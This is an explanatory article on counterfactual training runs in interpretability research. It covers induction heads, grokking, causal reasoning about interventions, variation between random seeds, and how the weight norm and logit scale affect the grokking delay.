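# Interpreting counterfactual training runs and compensation after interventions

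## Why researchers change a training run to explain a sudden change in learning

A counterfactual training run repeats an earlier training run of a neural network with one deliberate change. Researchers use such runs to explain abilities that the network acquired abruptly in the original run. When they find an internal structure that seems responsible for an ability, they train the network again with that structure blocked, encouraged or moved to a different point in training, and observe whether and when the ability still appears. The original run is called the baseline run, the altered run is the intervened run, and the suspected structure is the target mechanism.

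The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) modelled their method on optogenetics, a neuroscience technique for controlling the activity of chosen nerve cells. Sudden changes also matter for safety testing because a capability can appear after only a little more training, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Tests on a half-trained model therefore offer limited assurance about the finished one.

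### Training runs and checkpoints

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and updates them step by step. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and an algorithm called the optimiser changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its task is to predict the next token. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the probability given to the correct token is one half, and zero if that probability is one.

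The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It determines the initial weights and usually the order of the data, so two runs with the same code but different seeds end with different weights and may gain an ability at different steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to reconstruct how a network developed, but the spacing of the checkpoints limits the detail. In this literature, a phase transition is a sharp change in loss, structure or ability within a short stretch of training, and its onset is the step at which it begins according to a stated rule.

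### The induction head

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of transformers that interpretability researchers now use. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a numerical code for the token. Every layer adds its results to this vector. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no processing itself.

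Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and each one before it. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that position receives. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's stream. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

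An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern already present in the text. Suppose a model has read the sequence A B … A and must predict what comes next. The prediction takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the position just before it, and writes into B's residual stream a record that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A. The query matches the record stored at B, so the head attends to B.
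3. The head copies B's identity into the current position, which raises the model's score for B as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B. For example, in a passage about the Dursleys, it completes the name once the name has appeared. An ordinary transformer with a single attention layer cannot form an induction head, because a head compares only the contents of two positions, and without the earlier head's record, nothing stored at B shows what came before it.

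*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). Random tokens are the right test because knowledge of ordinary word order doesn't help predict them.

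### Two standard examples of sudden change

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning in 34 transformers over the course of training. By in-context learning they meant the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text, with no change to its weights. Their score compares the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap grew to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A gap of that size means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models had no such bump, formed no induction heads, and never developed much in-context learning.

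The other example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can generalise from them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of an operation table, such as division modulo 97, and tested them on the missing entries. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so it had to learn the arithmetic from the examples alone. When half the table was used for training, accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced the same delay on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

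Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. Their task was addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers, and test accuracy rose sharply after around 10,000 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set. The finished network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds by rotation. For inputs *a* and *b* it scores each candidate answer *c* by a sum of terms of the form

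cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *w* = 2π*k*/113,

over five values of *k*. Every term reaches its maximum when *c* is the correct answer, so there the waves reinforce one another, while elsewhere they tend to cancel.

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. They deleted the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much the loss on the training examples rose. Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised the examples without using those frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay (a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step) removed the memorised solution.

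### What timing and ablation leave open

Olsson and colleagues favour the explanation that induction heads produce in-context learning in the first example. A good argument for this is that the two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in model after model. But a third change could cause both. They suggest that the window may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with much else. For the large models, they had only about 15 checkpoints, too few to separate events that lie close together. Also, apart from a few experiments with a different dataset, they trained all their models on the same tokens in the same order, so the models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

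The order in which changes happen during training is only weak evidence of what caused them. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) followed the training of BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words. Some of its attention heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words, and only afterwards did its scores on a test of English grammar jump. This order rules out the jump in scores as the cause of the attention pattern, but it doesn't show that the attention pattern caused the jump. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation across random seeds between measures of the attention pattern and the models' abilities. In grokking, timing can mislead, because a researcher who looked at what was changing during the jump would see the model removing memorised answers, when most of the general method was already in place.

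Researchers usually try checkpoint ablation next. They remove a component, such as one attention head, from a saved network, run the network without retraining it, and measure how much performance is lost. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of these ablations on attention heads. In small models built only from attention layers, they found that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. The team did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

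This is strong evidence of functional necessity, meaning that the network as it now stands cannot perform the task without the component. Developmental necessity means that, under the given training setup, the network would not have learned the ability if the mechanism had never formed. Neither implies the other. A network might need a structure while learning but not afterwards, as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only while it is being built. A network may also depend entirely on a structure today even though it would have learned another method if that structure had never formed. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for induction heads, noting that ablating one in the final model does not establish that its formation caused the ability to develop.

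Ablation can also be misleading about how much a component matters. Chen and colleagues warn that a component may look essential only because it is entangled with others. Singh and colleagues warn of the reverse error, since other heads can make up for a missing one and hide its contribution. More checkpoints would not fix either problem. To find out whether a structure matters for learning, researchers have to intervene during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) make that case for induction heads in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

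### Kinds of training-time intervention

A training-time intervention is a change that acts while the network is learning its weights. Published experiments use seven main kinds:

- Architecture change: the network itself is slightly different. Olsson and colleagues, for instance, let each head blend a token's key with the preceding token's key, which makes induction heads easier to form.
- Hyperparameter change: the researcher alters a setting of the training procedure, such as the learning rate or weight decay. A close relative, in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), is to rescale the weights after every step so that their overall size stays at a chosen value.
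- Clamping: the training code fixes chosen activations (the intermediate values a network computes) at set values throughout training while the other weights learn, as in the work of Singh and colleagues.
- Added penalty: an extra term in the loss makes a structure costly or, with the sign reversed, rewards it. Chen and colleagues did both with attention between grammatically related words.
- Masking part of the loss: the model reads every token, but some of its predictions do not count. Şahin and colleagues left out the positions that an induction head could predict, 31.7% of their training tokens.
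- Changing the data: the researcher removes, adds or reorders examples. Power and colleagues varied the fraction of the operation table available for training.
- Adding or removing an activation direction: the training code adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, or removes one, while the weights adapt around it. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments with added vectors.

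### How the comparison can mislead

Researchers deliberately change one thing in a training run and compare the run with an unchanged baseline. That change affects the rest of training, and some of the later effects look like the one being studied or hide it.

The weights keep adapting after an intervention begins, and they may compensate by learning to cancel it. A run that looks unaffected therefore does not show that the target was irrelevant, because training may have undone the change. In the steering-vector experiments, the small set of trainable weights could have learned to subtract the added vector. The researchers compared the learned corrections with the vector and found them overwhelmingly at right angles to it, which counts against cancellation in that case.

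The network may instead acquire the same ability by a different mechanism. When Şahin and colleagues reduced the incentive to copy, their model formed fewer and weaker induction heads, yet it still learned from examples in its prompt to give answers that appeared nowhere in that prompt. The model may have developed a substitute for the induction heads, or the baseline model may never have relied on them for this kind of task. The ability's survival alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Some induction heads also remained, so the result is better evidence about a large reduction in copying than about its complete absence.

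Any claim that an intervention delayed a transition depends on a rule for when the transition begins, and papers use different rules. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* dates grokking from the first step with test accuracy of at least 90%, Power and colleagues used 99% for their learning-time curves, and Chen and colleagues looked for the sharpest bend in a curve. An intervention that makes a rise more gradual can move these dates by different amounts or leave no clear onset. In the BERT runs that suppressed grammatical attention throughout, neither the structure nor the ability had a clear onset. For a few operations, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their budget of steps, and such a censored run gives only a lower bound on the onset.

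An intervention may work through a side effect. A penalty aimed at one structure also changes the gradients and therefore the size of the weights, which can shift the timing of grokking on its own. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes a check for this. The experimenters trained a network with an added loss term and recorded its total weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, at every epoch. They then trained a second network without that term, from the same initial weights and on the same data, rescaling its weights at each step to follow the recorded values. If the added term had acted only through weight size, the second network would have shown the same change in grokking delay.

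## What a comparison between two training runs measures

When researchers compare an intervened run with a baseline run, they usually find a difference, such as how many steps later an ability appeared. Part of that difference may come from the intervention and part from chance variation between seeds. To separate the two, researchers need to define the intervention's effect over many possible runs.

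### The effect as a difference between distributions

Statisticians describe medical trials in terms of potential outcomes: the outcome a patient would have with the treatment, and the outcome the same patient would have without it. The same notation works for training. Let *s* stand for everything random in a run, including the initial weights and the order of the data, and let *Y* be an outcome such as the onset of a transition. Then *Y*₀(*s*) is the onset in an ordinary run with randomness *s*, and *Y*₁(*s*) is the onset with the same randomness plus the intervention. The average effect is

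E[*Y*₁(*s*)] − E[*Y*₀(*s*)],

where E is the average over all values of *s*.

A doctor sees only one of the two outcomes for each patient. A researcher can train the same network twice from the same seed and see both, but a single pair is still a poor guide to the average effect. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits the output of a retrained model into an expected value and a noise term that averages zero over runs. If the average onsets are μ₀ and μ₁, and the noise terms are ε₀ and ε₁, the same split gives

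*Y*₁(*s*) − *Y*₀(*s*) = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (ε₁ − ε₀).

A researcher with one pair sees only the total and can't tell how much of it is noise.

An intervention can change the average outcome across training runs, but it can also change other features of the distribution, such as its spread. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines the influence of a training example as the difference between the distributions with and without it. That difference can be measured as a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made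 the predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, an intervention on a mechanism could leave the average onset unchanged but make the onset vary more between runs.

An average over several runs can also be unlike any of them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomised its final attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% exam data, most of the models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around or above 25%.

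Suppose each training run either learns a task to 90% accuracy or scores zero, and 8 in 10 baseline runs learn it but only 4 in 10 intervened runs do. Average accuracy falls from 72% to 36% because the intervention made success less likely, even though successful runs are as accurate as before. With outcomes like these, researchers should report the share of successful runs separately from the average accuracy of those runs.

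### Total effects and effects with a mechanism held fixed

Comparing training runs with and without a penalty on attention measures the penalty's total effect, including its side effects. Clamping the mechanism at one value throughout training instead measures how holding it there affects the ability. The two results match only if the penalty holds the mechanism at that value and does nothing else.

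The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave formulas for separating such paths, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) restates. Let *A* be 1 in runs with the penalty and 0 in runs without it, and let *M* be the mechanism. The controlled direct effect of the penalty, with *M* held at the value *m*, is, up to a choice of sign,

E[*Y* | do(*A* = 1, *M* = *m*)] − E[*Y* | do(*A* = 0, *M* = *m*)],

where "do" means that the researcher sets the variables instead of just observing them. To estimate it for a penalty on induction heads, a researcher could train networks with and without the penalty while switching induction heads off in both. Any remaining difference must come from something else that the penalty does. The choice of *m* matters, though. If no network acquires the ability with its induction heads off, the two groups will look identical, however strong the penalty's side effects are.

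Effects along different paths can also cancel. If losing a mechanism delays a transition by 3,000 steps and a side effect of the same penalty brings it forward by 3,000, the total effect is zero even though the mechanism affects the transition's timing.

A grokking experiment may contain a partial case of this. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's internal representations spread over the available dimensions, from 0 (a single direction) to 1 (perfectly even). In all ten seeds, this measure fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, an average of 1,020 steps earlier. When they mixed the representations during training to prevent the fall, grokking came 5,020 steps later. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the baseline's weight norm, the delay was 8,304 steps.

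The second figure is what Pearl calls a natural direct effect, the effect of the intervention when one side variable takes the values it would have had without the intervention. If both figures are right, mixing also changed the weight norm in a way that sped up grokking and hid part of the delay. The gap between the figures is uncertain because the first is itself imprecise. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if mixing had no effect. A replayed-trajectory control estimates the natural indirect effect through the weight norm, using a plain run that follows the norm recorded from the run with mixing.

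### The argument from a missing ability

Many papers that use training-time interventions rely on a short argument: the intervened run lacks mechanism *M* and lacks ability *C*, so *M* mattered for *C*. The argument needs four premises:

1. The intervention really changed *M*.
2. The change reached *C* by no path that bypasses *M*.
3. The difference in *C* is larger than the variation between runs of the same setup.
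4. The researchers measured *C* at comparable points in the two runs.

The BERT experiment of Chen and colleagues is a useful test case. With their penalty, the network minimised

*L* = *L*(ordinary) + λ Σ γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses grammatical attention and a negative λ promotes it. With suppression throughout training, the jump in grammar scores never came.

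They tested the first premise with a manipulation check. They used the attention weights to guess which word each word depends on, and compared the guesses with a standard set of parsed sentences. The penalty made the guesses less accurate. But the penalty and the check both concern direct attention between connected words. A network might avoid the penalty and score low on the check while still passing grammatical information through a third word. The check therefore supports a claim about this attention pattern, and a weaker claim about grammatical processing in general.

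The fourth premise is harder to judge because the suppressed models were also worse at their basic task of filling in masked words, both early and late in training. A suppressed model may therefore lack grammar at a given step because it lacks this attention pattern, or because it is behind in general. Comparing models with equal loss would help distinguish these cases.

### Woodward's conditions

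The philosopher James Woodward has worked out what the second premise requires. In his account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an ideal intervention *I* on *M* with respect to *C* meets four conditions:

- *I* alone determines the state of *M*, overriding its usual causes.
- *I* has no route to *C* that bypasses *M*.
- Nothing that causes *I* also affects *C* by a route that bypasses *M*.
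- *I* leaves all other causes of *C* unchanged, except those on the path from *I* through *M* to *C*.

Woodward illustrates the second condition with a placebo effect. Patients recover after taking an inert drug because being treated helps them. A doctor who gave out the drug at random would still find that recovery followed treatment. Sham interventions test for a similar effect in training, where an added loss term delays an ability simply because it disturbs learning, whichever structure it targets.

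A penalty fails the first condition because it pushes against the mechanism while the ordinary loss still pushes towards it. Clamping comes closer to meeting that condition. The third condition holds when researchers fix the schedule of an intervention in advance. It can fail if they decide to intervene after seeing how a run is going, because whatever prompted the decision may also affect the ability.

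The exception in the fourth condition matters a great deal for neural networks. If other heads change because *M* is missing, they are downstream of *M*, and their changes are part of the effect of removing *M*. But if they change because the penalty altered their gradients directly, the condition fails. Stated exactly, then, the second premise is that the intervention affects *C* only through *M* and leaves every cause of *C* that isn't downstream of *M* as it would have been in the baseline run.

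The BERT experiment shows how hard this is to establish. In the suppressed runs, the loss dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before the main drop in ordinary runs, which came between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Chen and colleagues infer that the model was learning another strategy, which grammatical attention normally crowds out. If so, the early drop is downstream of *M* and raises no problem. But a penalty that changed how all the attention heads learn could also produce an early drop, and the loss curve is consistent with both explanations. Truong and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because mixing representations may slow learning in ways unrelated to the measure they wanted to control. They explicitly do not claim a fully causal relationship.

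### How much runs differ without a deliberate intervention

The third premise is hard to meet early in training, when training is extremely sensitive to small disturbances. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained small image-recognition networks up to a chosen step, made two copies, and changed one slightly. They trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness fixed. To compare the final networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measured how far the loss rose above the level expected from the two ends. A large rise, or barrier, means the networks reached different solutions.

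Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights had any effect. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not remove the barriers, which suggests that the networks differed in more than the order of their neurons.

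An intervention that begins at the first training step disturbs far more than one weight, so it will probably lead the network to a different solution even if its target is unrelated to the ability. The ability may still appear at the same time, because two networks can develop differently and reach the same level of performance at the same step. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks to similar levels of performance. Repeated runs are needed to determine whether an intervention changes when the ability appears.

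Some of that evidence shows a wide spread. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the Pythia language models, which have ten training runs at each of five sizes, with checkpoints throughout. They looked for the first checkpoint at which a model correctly continued a repeated string. Some runs of the smaller models never did so. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, but at scattered points in training. The test used a single prompt, and they found that onset also varies between prompts within one model, so an average over many prompts would probably vary less between runs.

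Other transitions in the same models are more regular. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four model sizes. It typically appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000, although the heads responsible were in different places in different models. This window is a small part of training, but its last step is about four times its first, and a delay of several hundred steps could easily fit inside it. For induction heads, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports tight confidence intervals on the onset across three seeds, in six combinations of batch size and context length.

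The spread can depend heavily on the setup. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained the additional Pythia runs, used statistics of the weights to divide each run into stages. In the 160-million-parameter models, the first change of stage came at step 2,000 for every seed. In the 410-million-parameter models, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600, even after the researchers excluded two runs with abnormal loss spikes.

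*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports grokking times for ten configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its mean, or 800 steps for a transition at step 10,000. It reached 18% in a configuration that was close to not grokking at all. An intervention that makes an ability harder to learn may push the network towards a similar point, and the intervened runs may then vary more than the baselines. Researchers therefore can't assume that the baseline spread applies to both groups.

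The order of events in training can vary less across seeds than their timing. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 across three seeds, but a particular change in the model's representations came before the ability in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed. It would take fewer runs to show that an intervention reversed such an order than to show that it delayed learning by 1,000 steps.

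### What a shared seed controls

Researchers often give the baseline and intervened runs the same random seed. Both networks then start from the same weights, so neither begins with an advantage by chance, and they usually see the same examples in the same order. If the intervention begins partway through training and the hardware gives exactly repeatable results, the two runs are identical up to that point.

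After that point, a shared seed controls much less. The weights differ, so the same batch of examples produces different updates, and the networks can diverge just as they did when Kwok and colleagues changed one weight. How much the shared seed helps depends on the correlation ρ between the onsets of paired runs. If onsets have variance σ² in both groups, the difference within a pair has variance

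2σ²(1 − ρ).

A shared seed halves the variance compared with independent seeds when ρ = 0.5, and makes no difference when ρ = 0. Researchers can estimate ρ only by training several pairs of runs.

Some interventions also break the match from the start. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the intervention changes the size of the network, the same seed produces unrelated initial weights. Removing examples from the data can shift every later batch, and so can adding a component that draws random numbers.

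Using the same seed for both runs lets us ask how an intervention affected one particular run. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes the effect of training data on a specific model, with all randomness fixed, from the average effect over retrainings. Similarly, *Y*₁(*s*) − *Y*₀(*s*) is the exact difference for one seed. But slightly changing an arbitrary weight might have shifted that run's onset by just as much. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward notes that a claim about what would happen if an intervention set a variable to some value is most naturally a claim about every intervention that does so. A single pair of runs tests only one way of removing the mechanism, along one trajectory.

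### How many runs are enough

A calculation with ranks shows how much evidence a given number of runs can provide. Suppose a researcher has ten baseline runs and one intervened run, all with independent seeds, and the intervened run is the last to acquire the ability. If the intervention has no effect, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be last, so this result has a probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

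Suppose there are three runs of each kind, and all three intervened runs come after all three baselines. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose which three places in the order belong to the intervened runs. If the intervention has no effect, all 20 are equally likely, and only one has the intervened runs in the last three places, so the probability of this result is 1/20, or 5%. With *n* baseline and *k* intervened runs, this probability is *n*! *k*!/(*n* + *k*)!.

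| Baseline runs | Intervened runs | Probability that all intervened runs come last by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 19 | 1 | 1/20 (5%) |
| 3 | 3 | 1/20 (5%) |
| 10 | 2 | 1/66 (1.5%) |
| 4 | 4 | 1/70 (1.4%) |
| 5 | 5 | 1/252 (0.4%) |

A second intervened run is therefore more useful than nine extra baseline runs. With three runs of each kind, as in the BERT experiment, the lowest p-value this test can give is 5%, and the p-value is higher if the two groups overlap at all.

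These figures assume that the researcher predicted a delay before seeing the results. If an earlier appearance would have counted as a finding too, the probabilities double, and three runs against three gives 1/10. Testing many abilities also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level. Widely spaced checkpoints cause ties, which make the calculation less exact. Censored runs are easy to rank, because they come last if all runs have the same budget of steps.

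Runs that share seeds call for a different calculation, since the two members of a pair are not independent. The natural comparison is then with an arbitrary disturbance of similar size. If the intervention does no more than that, the intervened run is equally likely to come before or after its partner. Three pairs all showing a delay have a probability of 1/8, and five pairs have a probability of 1/32.

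*f-INE* (2025) takes a related approach to training data, defining an example's influence through a hypothesis test between two distributions of runs. Any such test addresses only the third premise, because with enough runs, it will detect a side effect just as reliably as an effect of the mechanism.

### From the intervened run back to the baseline

Even if all four premises hold, they support a conclusion only about what happens when researchers remove *M*. To conclude that the baseline run acquired *C* through *M*, researchers must also establish that *M* was producing the gain in *C* when *C* appeared in that run. Otherwise, removing *M* may have blocked more than the route the baseline run took. For example, *M* might help another structure form, and that structure might produce the gain in *C*. If *C* survives the removal of *M*, researchers also can't safely conclude that *M* was irrelevant,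 since a backup mechanism can take over.

Evidence for this premise has to come from the baseline run. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of individual heads from the first Pythia checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint just before it. They found the 16 heads whose patterns most raised the probability of the correct answer, and copying those patterns together recovered most of the jump in performance. This is good evidence that new attention patterns produced the jump in that run, although the recovery would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts, because the team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would have learned another way to do the task if those patterns had never formed.

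Chen and colleagues' BERT experiment provides stronger evidence for the claim that suppressing grammatical attention prevents a model from learning grammar than for the claim that ordinary models learn grammar through this attention. In the baseline runs, grammatical attention appeared before grammatical ability, but the two did not correlate across seeds.

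## Architecture, hyperparameter and data changes that move a transition

Many training-time interventions act on the target mechanism indirectly. Researchers change the architecture, a hyperparameter or the data to make the mechanism easier or harder to form, then check whether the ability shifts accordingly. These changes are easy to make, but they affect much more of training than the target mechanism.

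### Smeared keys

To test whether induction heads produce in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix every key with the key of the preceding token. At position *j*, the new key is

*k*′ⱼ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where α is a number that each head learns during training and σ is a function that turns it into a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 1, the head is almost an ordinary one. At lower values, each key also carries information about the token before.

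With smearing, the key at B in the sequence A B … A contains part of A's key. The query from the second A can match that part directly, so the head attends to B and copies it. Smearing replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for this copying.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models barely show, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues had reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major contributors to in-context learning, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time, but they do not report such a split.

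The one-layer result also counts against the idea that learning to combine heads across layers is the common cause of both changes, since a one-layer model can't do that. But smeared keys help any head that uses two adjacent tokens, such as one that recognises a word split into two pieces, so some of the gain could come from heads like that. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where induction heads may be only part of the explanation.

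### The weight norm and the grokking delay

Experiments on grokking have measured how the delay before generalisation grows with the strength of an intervention. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* describes a small feed-forward network learning addition modulo 59. In ordinary training, the network's weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) rose during memorisation and then fell under weight decay. The network generalised once the norm had fallen to about 55. That value hardly changed with the amount of training data, so it looked like a threshold the network had to reach.

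To test this, the experimenters held the norm at ρ times the critical value by rescaling all the weights after every step. They used 16 seeds for each value of ρ.

| Held norm as a multiple of the critical value (ρ) | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network generalised at every norm, so the critical value is not a threshold. Up to about ρ = 1.25, the time to generalise roughly follows

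*T*(ρ) = *T*(1) × exp(7.5(ρ − 1)).

Raising ρ by 0.1 multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1. The same exponent fitted four sizes of addition table, but above ρ = 1.25 the time grew more slowly than this rate predicts. The learning rate had a smaller effect, with an eightfold increase shortening the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

The clamp has to be sustained. After a single rescaling of the weights, the norm drifted back and the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. Constant rescaling at ρ = 1 caused essentially no delay, which suggests that the effect comes from the norm's value rather than the act of rescaling. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, small transformers held at a low norm generalised a median of 8.6 times sooner than their baselines, which provides some independent support.

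The exponent doesn't carry over to other networks, though. In a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, it was about 15, so raising ρ by 0.1 multiplied the time by 4.5. Layer normalisation rescales activations to a standard size, so the size of the weights before it has little effect on the output. With it, clamping any one group of weights changed the time by a factor of about two at most. Most language models use some such normalisation, so this law is a poor guide to them.

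### From weight norm to logit scale

A network's logits are its raw scores for the possible answers, and larger weights generally produce larger logits. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, argues that the norm delays grokking mainly through them. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*)),

where the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose there are 59 answers and the wrong ones all have the same logit. If the correct answer leads by 5, its probability is 72%, and if it leads by 10, its probability is 99.7%. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct logit is *p* − 1, so doubling the lead shrinks that gradient about a hundredfold. This is softmax saturation. A network with large logits gets very little training signal from examples it has memorised, even if it has not yet found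 a general method.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) supports this account with a different intervention. Penalising the size of the logits led to grokking without weight decay or any other regularisation.

Truong separated the effect of weight norm from that of logit size by dividing the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. This changes the effective size of the logits while the norm stays clamped. For addition modulo 59, raising the norm by 15% increased the median time to generalise from 3,675 steps to 12,600. With the norm still raised, a temperature of 1.7 reduced the median to 3,450. Truong estimated that restoring the logits to their baseline size with temperature would remove 83% of the extra delay, and 89% for addition modulo 97.

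Most of the weight-norm effect in these networks therefore comes from logit size. The result depends on the loss function. With mean-squared error, which compares the outputs with fixed target values, the targets largely determine logit size. Raising the norm by 15% still delayed generalisation, but by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.4, and through another mechanism that Truong did not identify.

### Gradient filtering and batch size

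Some changes speed up a transition without targeting a particular structure. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) treated each weight's successive gradients as a signal over time. It associated the signal's rapid fluctuations with memorisation and its slow, persistent part with generalisation. Amplifying the slow part made grokking more than 50 times faster.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* reports a much smaller gain from one version of Grokfast, which adds a multiple of a running average of past gradients to each new gradient. All five runs generalised, but the median run took 77% as long to do so as its paired baseline. The experiments used different setups, so this is evidence that the benefit varies and doesn't refute the original result. Grokfast amplifies whatever is consistent across gradients, so if a circuit and an ability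 both appear earlier, that is only weak evidence that the circuit produces the ability.

Batch size is similarly broad. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the number of weight updates before induction heads begin to form:

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

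According to the formula, increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 makes the transition happen after fewer updates but more tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, it happens after about 2,800 updates (46 million tokens) with a batch of 16 and about 1,300 updates (170 million tokens) with a batch of 128. The number of updates falls by about half, but each update uses eight times as many tokens.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) shows that as a language model trains, its predictions get better at explaining how long people spend reading each word, then get worse. In the Pythia models, the peak comes at around 2 billion tokens, which is also about when specialised attention heads form. Either the amount of text or this transition could be responsible for the peak. To separate the two, Aoyama and Wilcox trained small models with different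 batch sizes. The transition came much earlier in these models, at around 64 million tokens in some cases, and the peak moved with it on three of four sets of reading data.

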